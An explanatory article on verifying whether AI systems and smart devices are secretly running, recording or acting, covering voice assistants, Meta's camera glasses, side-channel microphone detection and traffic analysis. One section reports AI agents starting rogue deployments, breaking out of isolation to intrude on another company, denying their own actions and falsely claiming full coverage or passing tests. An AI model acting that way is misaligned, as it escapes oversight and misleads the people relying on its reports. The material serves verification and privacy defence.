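# How to tell whether an AI system is secretly running, recording or acting

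## What it means for an AI system to be secretly active

An AI system is secretly active when it computes, records or acts while the people it affects believe that it is doing nothing, or something else. The system may be a smart speaker, a program with access to a company's files, or a model running on thousands of processors in a data centre. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and controls its software. The verifier is an outsider, such as a householder, an auditor or a foreign government, who wants to know whether the system is active and does not take the operator's word for it. The system's declared work is whatever the operator says it is doing, even if the operator says it is doing nothing.

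### Computing, sensing and acting

"Active" can mean three things, and a check for one may miss the others. A system is computing when a processor runs its software. It is sensing when it takes in sound, images or other data from its surroundings. It is acting when it changes something outside itself, for instance by sending a message or deleting a file.

Running, recording and acting don't always happen together or in the same place. A model that sorts a batch of old documents does a lot of computing without recording anything around it. A hidden microphone with a memory card can record without any AI. An AI agent (a system that takes actions through software with little or no human direction at each step) can empty a mailbox with a few short requests while most of the computing happens in another company's building, so a power meter in the victim's office would register almost nothing.

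AI computing takes two main forms, training and inference. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes training as creating a model and inference as using it to do work. Only training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Large models are trained and run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once, but some inference needs only a small low-power chip. For example, Home Assistant, a home-automation project, offers a model that detects a spoken wake word on such a chip. A speaker that listens for its wake word this way is running AI even while it waits.

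### The states between off and on

A voice assistant passes through several states that look much alike from across the room.

| State | Computing | Sensing | What leaves the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power | No | No | Nothing |
| Standby, microphones cut off | Yes, a little | No | Perhaps status messages, but no new sound |
| Listening for the wake word | Yes, inference on a small model | Yes, into a short memory that new sound overwrites | No audio |
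| Recording | Yes | Yes, and the device keeps the sound | Nothing yet |
| Sending | Yes | Usually, though the microphone may have stopped | Audio, or text made from it |

Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) describes how its Echo speakers move between these states. Pressing the microphone button electrically disconnects the microphones and lights a red lamp, and the circuit cannot power both at once. When the microphones are on, the speaker compares the sound in the room with the pattern of its wake word, using a short audio buffer in temporary memory that it continually overwrites. If it detects a match, it turns its light ring blue, connects to Amazon's servers and starts streaming audio. The servers then check for the wake word again with more powerful software and stop processing the audio if they cannot confirm it.

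The audio that the speaker sends to the servers begins before the wake word. Amazon's *Wake Word Verification Requirements*, which sets rules for companies that build Alexa into their own products, requires 500 milliseconds of sound from before the word. The servers then check for the wake word a second time, so if somebody says "election" and the speaker mistakes it for "Alexa", the sound has already left the house by the time the servers reject it.

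According to Amazon, the Echo stores no audio itself, so recording and sending happen together. Other devices can record first and send later. In September 2026 the reviewers at Gamers Nexus, working with security researchers, published tests of several LG televisions. Malwarebytes' *LG TV flaws could let attackers listen in, even in standby mode* (2026) reports that a television under the researchers' control recorded audio while it appeared to be off, stored it while offline, and sent it once the connection returned. LG rejected the investigation's broader claims. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *LG strongly denies TV spying claims*, it said its televisions process voice data only when someone holds down the remote's voice button or speaks a wake phrase. The two accounts are compatible on this point, because the researchers had broken into the television first. Their test showed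 that the hardware can record this way, but not whether LG's own software routinely does so.

Many owners do not trust any of the intermediate states. According to *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (2026), people who want to be sure that a speaker cannot hear them often unplug it, even though it has a mute button and they will have to wait for it to restart. Their caution has some basis, because a mute setting in a menu is different from a button that cuts a wire. ChannelNews' *LG Smart TVs Are Hard Core Spying Devices Both On & Off* reports a warning from Gamers Nexus that switching off a television's main microphone in the settings may leave a second one working.

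### Where concealment comes from

Sometimes a device records while its owner thinks it is idle, though nobody intended this. The maker's design or a bug can be the cause. *The Smart² Speaker Blocker* (2019) describes a journalist whose early review unit of Google's Home Mini recorded everything and sent it to Google around the clock. A maker that did not intend the recording has no reason to obstruct an investigation, and ordinary traces such as network traffic should expose the fault.

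Hidden use is harder to detect when the operator is the one hiding it, because the operator usually owns the logs and the meters. Harack and colleagues plan for a party that complies only when cheating would get it caught. Such a data-centre operator might declare routine customer work while secretly training a forbidden model.

In other cases an intruder has modified the device without its maker or owner knowing. An older example is "Weeping Angel", a program that WikiLeaks attributed to the CIA in 2017. It reportedly put Samsung televisions into a "Fake-Off" mode, in which the set looked off while it recorded the room, according to Consumer Reports. Even an honest description from the maker doesn't help in such cases, because the intruder has changed the software.

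The newest source of secret activity is the AI system itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation by the company. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, so its conclusion about hiding them is more likely to be out of date than its conclusion about starting them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) mentions an OpenAI case in which agents that were supposed to run in isolation coordinated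 to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

An operator's claim that its system is secretly listening can also be false, so it needs testing as much as a denial does. Cox Media Group, an American media company, sold an advertising service called "Active Listening", which it said used AI to pick up conversations from people's devices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that the service used no voice data and that customers were getting email lists from data brokers, resold at a markup, as Quartz (2026) reported. Cox agreed to pay $880,000 in a settlement that the FTC finalized in August 2026, according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026).

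### Why the system's own answer is weak evidence

The easiest check is to ask the system. Abril (2020), in *Smart speakers can mistakenly record audio nearly 20 times per day*, noted that voice assistants deny recording private conversations when their owners ask, although a study that month had found that they sometimes recorded by mistake, but not constantly. According to Amazon, a speaker also records the spoken questions it answers and sends them to a server, which would include a question about whether it is recording.

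An assistant's answer to "Are you recording?" is evidence only to the extent that it depends on whether the assistant is recording. Suppose it replies "no" 99 times in 100 when it is idle and 98 times in 100 when it is recording. Hearing "no" then raises the odds that it is idle by only about 1%. It is reasonable to expect numbers like these because a chatbot composes its reply from its training and the text it receives. Unless an engineer has arranged for that text to include the state of the microphone, the reply doesn't depend on whether the microphone is on.

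A chatbot may deny having information that it has been given. Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, launched a chatbot called My AI in 2023. Kahn and Robison (2023), in *Snap's 'My AI' chatbot tells users it doesn't know their location*, report that the software developer David An got the bot to reveal its hidden instructions, which included the user's city and a rule against mentioning the location unless it was relevant. When asked directly, My AI replied that it had no access to An's location. In another user's screenshots, it gave the same reply and then named the nearest McDonald's. The AI ethicist Mhairi Aitken objected to calling this a lie, since lying requires intent, but the distinction hardly matters to someone checking what the system does. Snap's *An Explainer* (2023) announced changes meant to clarify when the bot has the location and when it does not. Outlook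 India's *Snapchat's "My AI" chatbot posted a story then stopped responding* recounts that My AI also denied one of its own actions. After it published a post to Snapchat's Stories, it told a user that it had not done so because it was incapable of posting.

Those models are old, but the problem persists in better ones. Smyth and colleagues gave twelve recent models folders of files to review and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as touched if even one line unique to it appeared anywhere in the agent's tool output. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent still left at least one file untouched, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs the report either claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap. Nobody had asked the agents to hide anything, and the prompts invited them to explain the scope of their review. *Plans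 They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which an agent stated "All tests pass" although none of the twelve actions in its log ran a test. Reviewing files is different from using a microphone, but these agents had access to evidence that contradicted their reports, which a chatbot answering a question about its microphone often lacks.

A model may have some ability to detect its own internal activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that insert a known concept into a model's internal activity and test whether the model's report depends on it. The reports are sometimes accurate, but the ability is inconsistent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes from the wider literature that any such access is narrow, unreliable and dependent on the experimental setup. Knowledge of its own internal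 activity also would not tell a model whether another program on the same device is saving sound.

### The order of an investigation

A reliable check starts with a claim specific enough to be proven false. "This speaker is not spying" is too vague to test. A better claim is "Between midnight and six, this speaker sends no speech from the bedroom unless someone says the wake word", which specifies a device, a period and an activity. It covers sensing and sending, not computing.

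The next step is to list the traces that the activity would leave if the claim were false. Streaming would show up as network traffic, and perhaps as a lit ring, a rise in power draw or an entry in the owner's account. The list should also cover activity that leaves smaller traces, such as sending text instead of audio. Amazon's rules specify 320 bytes of audio every 10 milliseconds, or about 115 megabytes an hour. If the device first turned the speech into text, an hour of talk, at roughly 9,000 words, would need only about 50 kilobytes, so a verifier who looks only for large transfers would miss it.

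Every item on the list depends on an instrument that somebody controls. The maker controls the account history and, on many devices, the light; the householder may control the router. In a company, the operator under suspicion often keeps the logs. A hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from data, helps a little because changing even one character of the data changes the fingerprint. A verifier who takes the hash of a log on Monday can tell on Friday whether anyone has edited Monday's entries, but can't use it to detect an event that nobody entered. With attestation, a chip provides a signed statement about the software loaded on it, so the verifier relies less on the operator and more on the chip's maker.

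Before relying on an instrument, the verifier should run a positive control, which means starting a known activity on purpose and checking whether the instrument registers it. For example, the verifier could say the wake word at 9:00 and look for network traffic at that time. If none appears, then a night without traffic on the same instrument is no evidence that the device was inactive. If traffic does appear, the instrument can detect live streaming of that kind, but it may still miss a small text file that the device holds for a week before sending.

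How long to watch depends on how rare the activity is. If it happens at random r times a day on average, the chance of seeing none of it in T days is e^(−rT), even with a perfect instrument. For something that happens once a day on average, the chance of seeing nothing is 37% over one day and 5% over three. An instrument that catches only half the events has to run twice as long to give the same chances. The formula assumes random timing, so it doesn't apply to a modified television that waits for its connection to return before acting.

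The last step, best taken before collecting any data, is to write down what detecting nothing would mean. Harack and colleagues explain that this is hard because an operator can demonstrate that a process exists by displaying it, but showing that no hidden process exists means accounting for everything else. One approach is to count a finite resource. If a data centre has 1,000 GPUs and the verifier can account for the full use of 950, hidden work can use at most the other 50, provided that there are no undeclared chips. Power measurements can support a similar limit. In the home, the result is also limited: over nine nights, this speaker sent no transfer above a stated size through this router. That does not establish what the speaker stored or whether it could send data by another route.

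### False alarms add up

Detectors also raise alarms when nothing is happening. For example, a detector might check a device every five minutes, or 288 times a day, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning it flags one in a hundred innocent observations. On an idle device, it would raise about 2.9 alarms a day on average, and if the checks are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in a day would be 94%.

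If the device really does record during one check each day, and the detector never misses it, the verifier sees nearly four alarms a day, of which one is genuine. Any single alarm therefore has only about a 26% chance of being right. The daily total is also weak evidence, because its standard deviation from chance alone is about 1.7, more than the one extra alarm that the recording adds.

Pooling alarms over many days makes it easier to tell a recording device from an idle one. Over 30 days, an idle device should produce about 86 alarms, give or take 9, while the recording device should produce about 116. Genuine alarms grow in proportion to the number of days, but random scatter grows only with its square root, so a difference too small to detect in one day exceeds three standard deviations after 30. Timing can also help. Two false alarms in a row should occur only about once in 35 days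 if the checks are independent, but a refrigerator that switches on at the same hour every night and disturbs the detector for ten minutes breaks that assumption.

Pooling also makes the calculation sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the true rate had been 1.35% instead of 1%, an idle device would have produced the same 116 alarms. The verifier therefore has to measure the rate beforehand, using the same model of device in the same kind of room, when independent evidence shows that the device is idle.

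## Checking whether a microphone or camera is on

Most people who wonder whether a device is recording look for a light. The light's reliability depends on what connects it to the sensor, the chip that turns sound or an image into an electrical signal. Some devices instead have an on-screen icon, a shutter or a switch, and each can be misleading in a different way.

### What has to go wrong before a signal misleads

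A light gives the strongest evidence when it shares a power line with the sensor, because software then cannot turn on the camera without also turning on the light. The camera can run unnoticed only if the light burns out or somebody covers it or rewires the device. Amazon's red mute light is on when the speaker is muted, so if it burns out, a muted speaker looks live, which is a safer error than a running camera that looks idle.

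Other lights are controlled by firmware, the software that controls a device's hardware. Such a light can stay off during recording because of a bug, a change made by an intruder, or the maker's decision that a certain kind of recording does not need a light. *TickTock* (Ramesh, Hadi and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2014 study by Brocker and Checkoway, along with several news reports, on attackers who turn off a laptop webcam's light and spy through the camera. If software alone can do this, the connection between the camera and its light must depend on something software can control, whatever the maker intended.

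Windows 10 and macOS 12 both show an on-screen icon while a program uses the microphone. The operating system controls the icon, so it helps against a misbehaving program, such as a version of Zoom for the Mac that kept capturing audio after meetings had ended. It does not help against an intruder who controls the operating system, and it can't be seen when the screen is off.

With a shutter over the camera, the user doesn't have to trust software. A shutter fails if it doesn't close fully or if the device has a second camera, and it doesn't stop the microphone from recording. Microphones need a switch that cuts their power. The laptop maker Purism builds such switches into its machines, and Apple's MacBooks from 2019 onward disconnect the microphone in hardware when the user closes the lid. Dell's version works through the operating system, so an intruder who controls the operating system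 may be able to undo it.

An owner can't tell from the outside whether a mute button physically disconnects the microphone or only mutes it in software. Ramesh and colleagues tested eight smart speakers and similar devices. On four of them, they still detected what looked like the microphone's timing signal after pressing the physical mute button. They think these four probably mute in software. The devices may not be recording while muted, but their owners depend on the software to prevent it.

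### Meta's smart glasses

The person who needs to know whether camera glasses are recording is usually a stranger to the wearer and has no access to the device. Meta has put a recording light on its glasses since the first model in 2021, according to *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Meta told buyers of that model that the light lets people know when the wearer is taking a photo or video. A bystander who relies on the light has to trust that the wearer hasn't tampered with it and that Meta's software will turn it on.

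Meta designed its smart glasses so that the camera won't start if something covers the recording light, but a market in modified glasses developed anyway. The OECD's *Meta Ray-Ban Smart Glasses Hacked for Covert Surveillance*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, collects press reports from October 2025 about a hobbyist who disabled the light and sold the modification online, for 60 dollars according to one headline.

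In July 2026 Meta said it was extending the safeguard so that the camera would also stop working if somebody had tampered with the light (Moon, *Meta says it will disable the camera on its glasses*, July 8, 2026). Meta also said it was removing Facebook Marketplace listings from people who offered to disable the light, and that it might ban their accounts or sue them.

Meta's smart glasses checked for a covered recording light only when a recording started, so they could not detect a light covered later (Android Authority, *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole*, 2026). On August 27, Alex Himel, the Meta vice president responsible for the glasses, announced an update that also checks during the recording and stops the camera if the light is blocked. Kuo (2026), in *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording*, points out that the time between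 checks determines how long a wearer can keep recording after covering the light. Meta has not said how often the glasses check, how they detect a blocked light or which firmware version contains the change.

The update worked in independent testing, according to TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit*, published on September 23. However, the glasses may not recognise every obstruction. Hamburg's data protection authority, which handles Meta's services in Germany, took a pair apart and published a 53-page report on September 10. Its investigators could block the light completely without triggering the safeguard, according to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026).

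All these checks run on the recording device itself, which is in the wearer's possession. Kuo contrasts them with a design in an Apple patent application published in August 2026. A secure audio processor would generate a cue that recording is under way, and a separate secure microphone would verify that the cue played. Bystanders would then rely on Apple's chip and much less on the wearer or ordinary apps. Apple has not shipped the design.

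The light on Meta's smart glasses can stay dark while the camera is in use, even if it is undamaged and uncovered. Knake (2026), in *Meta's AI Modes Record Without the LED. Should Germany's Regulator Reconsider?*, found from Meta's own documents that the light turns on for photos and videos saved to the wearer's gallery but is off during AI functions. Nicolaus (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*, reports that when a wearer asked the AI about the surroundings, for instance to translate a menu, the Hamburg investigators saw the light glow weakly on the first-generation Wayfarer and not at all on the second. The second-generation light therefore cannot simply share the camera's power line. Software controls when it comes on, and Meta can change that in an update.

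A future model might leave the light off for much longer. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta was testing "super-sensing" glasses, which would collect sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds so that the wearer could later ask the AI what had happened. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of the report, executives had discussed keeping the light off while these features ran, though the plans could change. Meta would not store the raw sound and images, and the wearer could not open them. The company said it does not comment on internal prototypes. If Meta did build such glasses and kept the light off, they would be sensing for most of the day, and a bystander could not tell from the light whether they were on.

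### Whether bystanders notice the light

A working light is useful only if people see it and know what it means. The Hamburg investigators found the light practically invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight, and recognisable only to people who stood close and looked almost straight at the frame. During video, the first-generation light alternates between dim and bright, and the second-generation light between off and bright. According to PPC Land, the report described the second pattern as somewhat easier to see. Taking a still photo produces a flash of about one second.

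Nicolaus notes that the Hamburg report does not state the distances and angles at which the investigators tested the light, so these findings are less precise than they sound. In *This is the blink-and-you'll-miss-it sign that Meta glasses are recording*, a Tom's Guide reviewer found the light bright enough to notice even in daylight. However, the reviewer knew where to look and remarked that people who do not own the glasses would not know.

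Germany's Federal Network Agency, which can ban recording devices disguised as everyday objects, disagrees with Hamburg and considers the light a sufficient warning. It told Knake that it had not physically inspected the second-generation Wayfarer and could not yet assess the AI functions. *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken* (Reuter, 2026) quotes the Hamburg authority's conclusion that even a visible light does not inform people well enough, and that wearers should add a sign or tell people directly. *Smart Glasses* (Bergt, 2026) reported on November 25 that a German consumer association has sued over the glasses.

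In an informal test quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta's Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public*, Brian X. Chen of the New York Times took 200 photos and videos with the glasses in public, on trains, on trails and in parks, and saw nobody look at the light or object. If every capture had the same independent chance of drawing a visible reaction, 200 captures without one suggest that the chance is below about 1.5%. But some people may have seen the light and kept quiet, since, as Chen observed, it is rude to comment on a stranger's glasses. A better test would be to ask bystanders afterwards what they had seen and what they thought it meant.

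Meta seems to accept that people need to be taught what its camera light means. It has started an education campaign, including a billboard in Los Angeles that explains the light. But teaching people to look for the light can mislead them if they also learn to treat an unlit light as proof that the camera is off.

### Detecting a microphone by its clock signal

A side channel is a physical trace that a device leaves as it works, such as heat, power draw or radio emission. A verifier can measure it without relying on the maker's indicators. Ramesh and colleagues built TickTock, a system that uses a radio emission from laptop microphones.

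Many laptops have digital microphones, which use an analog-to-digital converter to turn the microphone's changing voltage into ones and zeros. A clock signal, a voltage that switches between two levels at a fixed rate, drives the converter. At clock rates of about 1 to 4.8 megahertz (million cycles per second), the microphone is active and draws about 0.5 milliamps. Below 0.25 megahertz, it enters sleep mode and draws less than a tenth of that. To save power, a laptop normally stops or slows the clock when no program is recording, so a fast clock is a sign that the microphone is capturing sound.

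Some of the clock signal escapes as radio emission. Where two parts of the circuit with different impedance (resistance to alternating current) meet, part of the signal bounces back. If the impedances are Z₁ and Z₂, the reflected fraction is roughly (Z₂ − Z₁)/(Z₂ + Z₁), and the emission grows with the mismatch. Mismatches typically occur at connectors and sharp bends in cables. A shared ground connection can also carry the signal to another part of the laptop, and on one Dell model it leaked out near the Wi-Fi antenna.

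The user holds a small probe against the laptop's case, within a few centimetres of the leak. An amplifier strengthens the signal, a $140 radio receiver digitises it, and a small computer searches it for a pattern. A signal that switches regularly between two levels produces peaks at its own frequency and at odd multiples of it, so a clock running at 2.048 megahertz also produces peaks at 6.144 and 10.240. TickTock requires at least three peaks from such a series. The lowest peak, at the clock's own frequency, doesn't have to be one of them, because it was missing from more than 60% of the successful measurements.

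Each laptop model needs to be calibrated once, because the clock frequency and the place where the signal leaks most strongly vary between models. The user scans the area around the microphone while it is recording and again while it is off, and the software picks the frequency that appears most often in the first scan and never in the second. A third scan finds the best spot for the probe, and that spot may be only a few square centimetres. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could do the calibration or that owners could share their results, but the user would then have to trust them. If spyware is already recording continuously during calibration, the clock signal will appear in both scans and the software will find no usable frequency, so the user will not get a false all-clear.

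The method worked on 27 of 30 laptops, including every Lenovo, Dell, HP and Asus model tested. On each of the 27, the team took 650 readings over three minutes with the microphone recording and 650 with it off. TickTock detected recording in 99.6% of the readings taken with the microphone on and raised no false alarms in the 17,550 taken with it off. If the readings were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 0.017%. TickTock can make a decision every half second, or 172,800 times a day, so that rate would mean about 30 false alarms a day unless the user waited for several positive readings in a row.

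Playing sound causes far more false alarms. The microphone and the speaker may share a clock, and on 20 of the 27 laptops, using the speaker produced the same signal as recording. With sound playing and the microphone off, TickTock gave the right answer in only 26.2% of readings on average. It did better on the six laptops released in 2019 or later, averaging 83.4%. Software can also make the test unreliable. Under Ubuntu 16.04, an old version of Linux, two of the three laptops that the team examined more closely kept the clock running all the time.

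TickTock can also miss recordings. To limit false alarms, the team designed it to report that the microphone is off when it detects another clock signal alongside the microphone's. Strong interference can cause misses as well. With a contactless card reader one centimetre from a magnetic probe, TickTock detected only 1.1% of recordings, but it detected more than 99% with the reader nine centimetres away. The interference did not affect an electric-field probe.

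The three failures were all MacBooks. Their microphones sit beside the keyboard, on short cables inside an aluminium case, and Ramesh and colleagues believe this weakens the emission too much to detect. One of the three gave off a possible clock signal, but only with some recording programs. The team then tried ten more MacBooks with a stronger amplifier and a better instrument. A frequency appeared only during recording on four of them, but it varied between models and matched none of the usual microphone clock rates. Apple may also use custom parts that communicate in a non-standard way.

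Results were weaker on other kinds of device.

| Device | Tested | Usable clock signal found |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 30 | 27 |
| Smartphones | 17 | 10 |
| Tablets | 7 | 5 |
| USB webcams | 8 | 4 |
| Smart speakers and displays | 8 | 2 |

Some of these devices use analog microphones, which need no clock, and phones have shorter cables that probably leak less. A smart speaker's microphone is already on while it waits for its wake word, so the team compared waiting speakers with muted ones. A positive reading therefore can't distinguish a speaker that is discarding sound from one that is sending it to a server. On laptops, too, TickTock detects that the microphone is capturing sound but not whether any program keeps it.

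### Recorders hidden in the room

TickTock also assumes that the user knows which device to test and that nobody has altered its hardware. It would not find a recorder taped under a table or a separate bug built into the laptop. Ramesh and colleagues mention earlier work by Valeros and Garcia, who used software-controlled radio receivers to find hidden microphones by their wireless transmissions. This method works only while a bug is transmitting, so it can miss a recorder that saves sound to a memory card instead.

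DeHiREC, a research prototype from 2023, was designed to find recorders of that second kind by detecting the weak radio emission from their analog-to-digital converters. It has to be close to the recorder to pick this up, so sweeping a room would mean moving the detector over every piece of furniture.

Another option is to make any recording useless, although this doesn't reveal whether anybody was recording. Several groups have built jammers, including one that fits in a bracelet, that play noise to stop nearby microphones from capturing intelligible speech. Some use ultrasound, which people cannot hear.

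### An order of checks for one room

Suppose several people want to talk in a meeting room from two to three o'clock without any device capturing the conversation. It makes sense to start with the steps that require the least trust in software.

1. **Take out whatever can leave.** Phones, watches, tablets and camera glasses go into another room, far enough away that they can't pick up speech. There is then no need to interpret their lights.

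2. **Unplug what has to stay.** Switching a television off with the remote control is not enough. A device with a battery needs its battery out as well, or should go with the phones.

3. **Use shutters and switches on anything that must keep running.** After muting a voice assistant, say its wake word. A reply proves that the mute has failed. Silence is weaker evidence, because the software may still receive the sound and merely not respond.

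4. **Test the lights from where people will sit.** Start a recording on purpose and look at the light from each chair, with the blinds and lamps as they will be during the meeting. Anyone who can't see it during this positive control cannot rely on it later. Repeat the test for each way of using the camera, because an AI function may not turn on the light that a video does.

5. **Probe any laptop that stays on.** This is practical only for people with the equipment and a calibrated model. Keep the speakers silent, then start a recording, stop it and start it again. The reading should change each time. If it stays positive when the recording stops, either the laptop leaves its clock running or another program is using the microphone, and the probe cannot tell which. If it changes as it should, leave the probe in place for the whole hour, since spyware may start recording after the check.

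6. **Search for things that do not belong.** Look under the table, behind furniture and at unfamiliar chargers or adapters. A radio receiver may then find a bug that is transmitting, provided that it can detect a known transmitter of similar strength in the same room. A small recorder that transmits nothing could still escape the search, which is a reason to choose the room at the last minute.

Recording is hardest to rule out this way on a voice assistant that must keep listening for its wake word. Lights and probes help little because the microphone runs whether or not the device keeps the sound. The data it sends over the network is better evidence.

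## Reading a home device's network traffic for signs of recording

A smart speaker on the home Wi-Fi sends its data, including any sound it uploads, through the router. Whoever controls the router can look for these uploads without trusting the speaker's maker, lights or app. Encryption hides what the data contain, so they have to infer from the size and timing of the traffic whether the speaker is uploading sound.

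### What encryption leaves visible

Devices send data in small units called packets. Encryption scrambles a packet's contents but doesn't hide its destination, size or timing. A device also usually looks up a server by name before contacting it, and the name often reveals whose server it is. An observer can therefore work out how much data a smart speaker sends to each company, and when.

The volume of traffic alone can rule out some kinds of recording. In *Quantitative Privacy Analysis of Amazon Echo Devices Through Network Traffic Monitoring*, Omosekeji (2025) captured 168 hours of Echo traffic with a $100 setup built around a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. When idle, the devices sent 151 kilobytes an hour, almost all of it to Amazon, and exchanged a short "heartbeat" message every two to three minutes to keep the connection open. In Alexa's standard audio format, 151 kilobytes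 would hold less than five seconds of sound, so the devices can't have been streaming the room, though they could have sent text. Omosekeji nevertheless describes the idle traffic as ongoing surveillance.

A device could hide its destinations by sending everything through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel to a single server. The sizes and timing of the packets would still give information about the device's activity. *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) describes TrafficSpy, a system that infers the activity of household devices from VPN traffic.

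A device that streams sound sends out a burst of data that starts soon after the sound and lasts about as long. Idle devices send bursts too, so a single burst after somebody speaks may be a coincidence. Mitev, Pazii and colleagues (2020) found in *LeakyPick* that idle Alexa devices sent a small burst every 20 seconds, a medium one every five minutes and a large one every ten hours.

### How often speakers record by mistake

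Voice assistants sometimes start recording when nobody has said the wake word, which researchers call a misactivation. *When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this happens by playing television to smart speakers from Amazon, Google, Apple and Harman Kardon. The team, from Northeastern University and Imperial College London, used 134 hours of dialogue from 12 Netflix shows, about a million words. They played all of it twice in the United States and twice in Britain, for a total of 536 hours. To detect misactivations, they filmed the speakers' lights, captured their network traffic, and checked the lists of recordings that Amazon and Google show to users.

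To set a threshold for detecting uploads, the team first recorded each speaker's traffic for a week without playing anything. They noted the highest rate at which the speaker sent data to its maker's servers in any one second, B. Then they asked it a short question at least 135 times, noted the peak rate each time, and took the lowest of those peaks, A. They set the threshold halfway between A and B, at (A + B)/2.

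| Speaker | Highest idle peak, B (KB/s) | Lowest peak during a question, A (KB/s) | Threshold (KB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Echo Dot | 8.9 | 15.5 | 12.2 |
| Harman Kardon Invoke | 9.7 | 17.4 | 13.6 |
| Google Home Mini | 41.7 | 50.5 | 46.1 |
| Apple HomePod | 145.9 | 6.9 | 76.4 |

The method works when the lowest traffic peak during a question is higher than the highest peak while the device is idle. On the HomePod, the highest idle peak was 21 times the lowest peak during a question, so the threshold missed real uploads and flagged unrelated traffic. The HomePod activations detected from traffic hardly overlapped with those detected by camera. On the other speakers, the two methods agreed on all of the Google Home Mini's misactivations, about 95% to 98% of the Echo Dots' and 81% of the Invoke's.

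Dubois and colleagues' best-known result, 0.95 misactivations an hour, is the worst case for a single speaker and show, a Google Home Mini with *The West Wing* playing. The highest average across all the shows was 0.40 an hour, for the Invoke and for the second-generation Echo Dot with "Echo" as its wake word. They found no evidence of constant recording. Most misactivations were short, but on the HomePod one in ten lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to capture part of a private conversation.

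Most misactivations were also hard to reproduce, typically recurring in fewer than a quarter of the experiments when the team replayed the same dialogue. If a phrase triggers a speaker a quarter of the time, a tester who plays it once has a 75% chance of missing the problem, which falls to about 6% after ten plays.

These rates come from tests in late 2019 and early 2020 and were probably out of date within a year or so. In Consumer Reports' *Measuring and Protecting Consumer IoT Privacy at Scale*, the Northeastern lab reported that speakers from all the manufacturers it retested still recorded by mistake, but much less than a year earlier.

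### Making a noise and watching the traffic

Dubois and colleagues had to measure each device model before setting its threshold. Mitev and colleagues wanted a detector that would also work on unfamiliar devices, such as a smoke alarm whose owner doesn't know it has a microphone. Their prototype, LeakyPick, cost less than $40 to build from a Raspberry Pi, an amplifier and a small loudspeaker. It makes a noise and checks whether any device's traffic changes.

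LeakyPick first records a device's traffic during a minute of silence. It then records for another minute while playing a word every ten seconds. It sorts the packets from each minute by size and compares the two distributions with a t-test, a standard test for a difference between averages. A low p-value from this test suggests that the traffic changed, and LeakyPick raises an alarm when p falls below about 0.43. Scientists more often use 0.05, so p is best understood here as a score that the team tuned on real traffic, not as the probability of a false alarm.

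The team reports 94% accuracy for eight devices: three smart speakers, a security hub, three cameras and a smoke alarm. The figure comes from controlled tests on four of them, the three speakers (Echo Dot, Google Home and HomePod) and the security hub (Hive Hub 360), which reacts to barking dogs and breaking glass. In those tests, LeakyPick detected 94% of audio transmissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6%. On traffic from three homes where people used the speakers normally, it detected 93%, with a false-alarm rate of 7%.

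A simpler method did slightly better in the controlled tests. It raised an alarm when a device's sending rate stayed above 23 kilobits a second for five seconds, and it detected 96% of transmissions with 4% false alarms. Requiring a sustained rise probably reduces false alarms from devices like the HomePod, whose idle traffic can spike for a second. A spy could compress speech enough to stay below 23 kilobits a second, though Mitev and colleagues expect the packet-size comparison to detect that.

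A 6% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring. A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds would raise about 173 false alarms a day for each device. The rate is much less of a problem in a deliberate test, because the verifier can repeat the noise. If the verifier makes five noises and counts a device as reacting only when the detector flags at least three, the chance of wrongly flagging a device that doesn't react falls to about 0.2%, assuming the results are independent. The chance of missing a device that does react also falls to about 0.2%.

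Mitev and colleagues also used LeakyPick to find 89 words that an Echo Dot mistakes for "Alexa", including "letter", "lecture" and "mixer". A synthetic voice spoke the words, and some did not activate the speaker when a person said them. When the synthetic voice said "Alexa", the speaker activated in only nine of ten attempts, so a verifier who says the wake word only once as a positive control might not activate it.

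### Whether muting stops the uploads

A 21-day experiment published in 2019 tested the mute button on two Echo Dots in a private home. Nobody there spoke to them on purpose, so every recording was accidental. The researchers grouped the traffic by similarity to find the pattern of an audio upload, then compared that pattern with all 21 days of traffic and the recordings listed in the Alexa app. They concluded that muting the microphones stopped both recording and streaming. Of the accidental recordings, 30% to 38% contained human conversation.

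The app did not properly list every recording. Dubois and colleagues found much smaller gaps in Amazon's and Google's lists. In four cases the speaker's light came on but no recording appeared in the list, and in three of the four the traffic suggested the speaker had sent audio. Traffic can't show whether the company failed to list a recording or received the audio and did not keep it. Either way, an owner who checks only the app could miss an upload.

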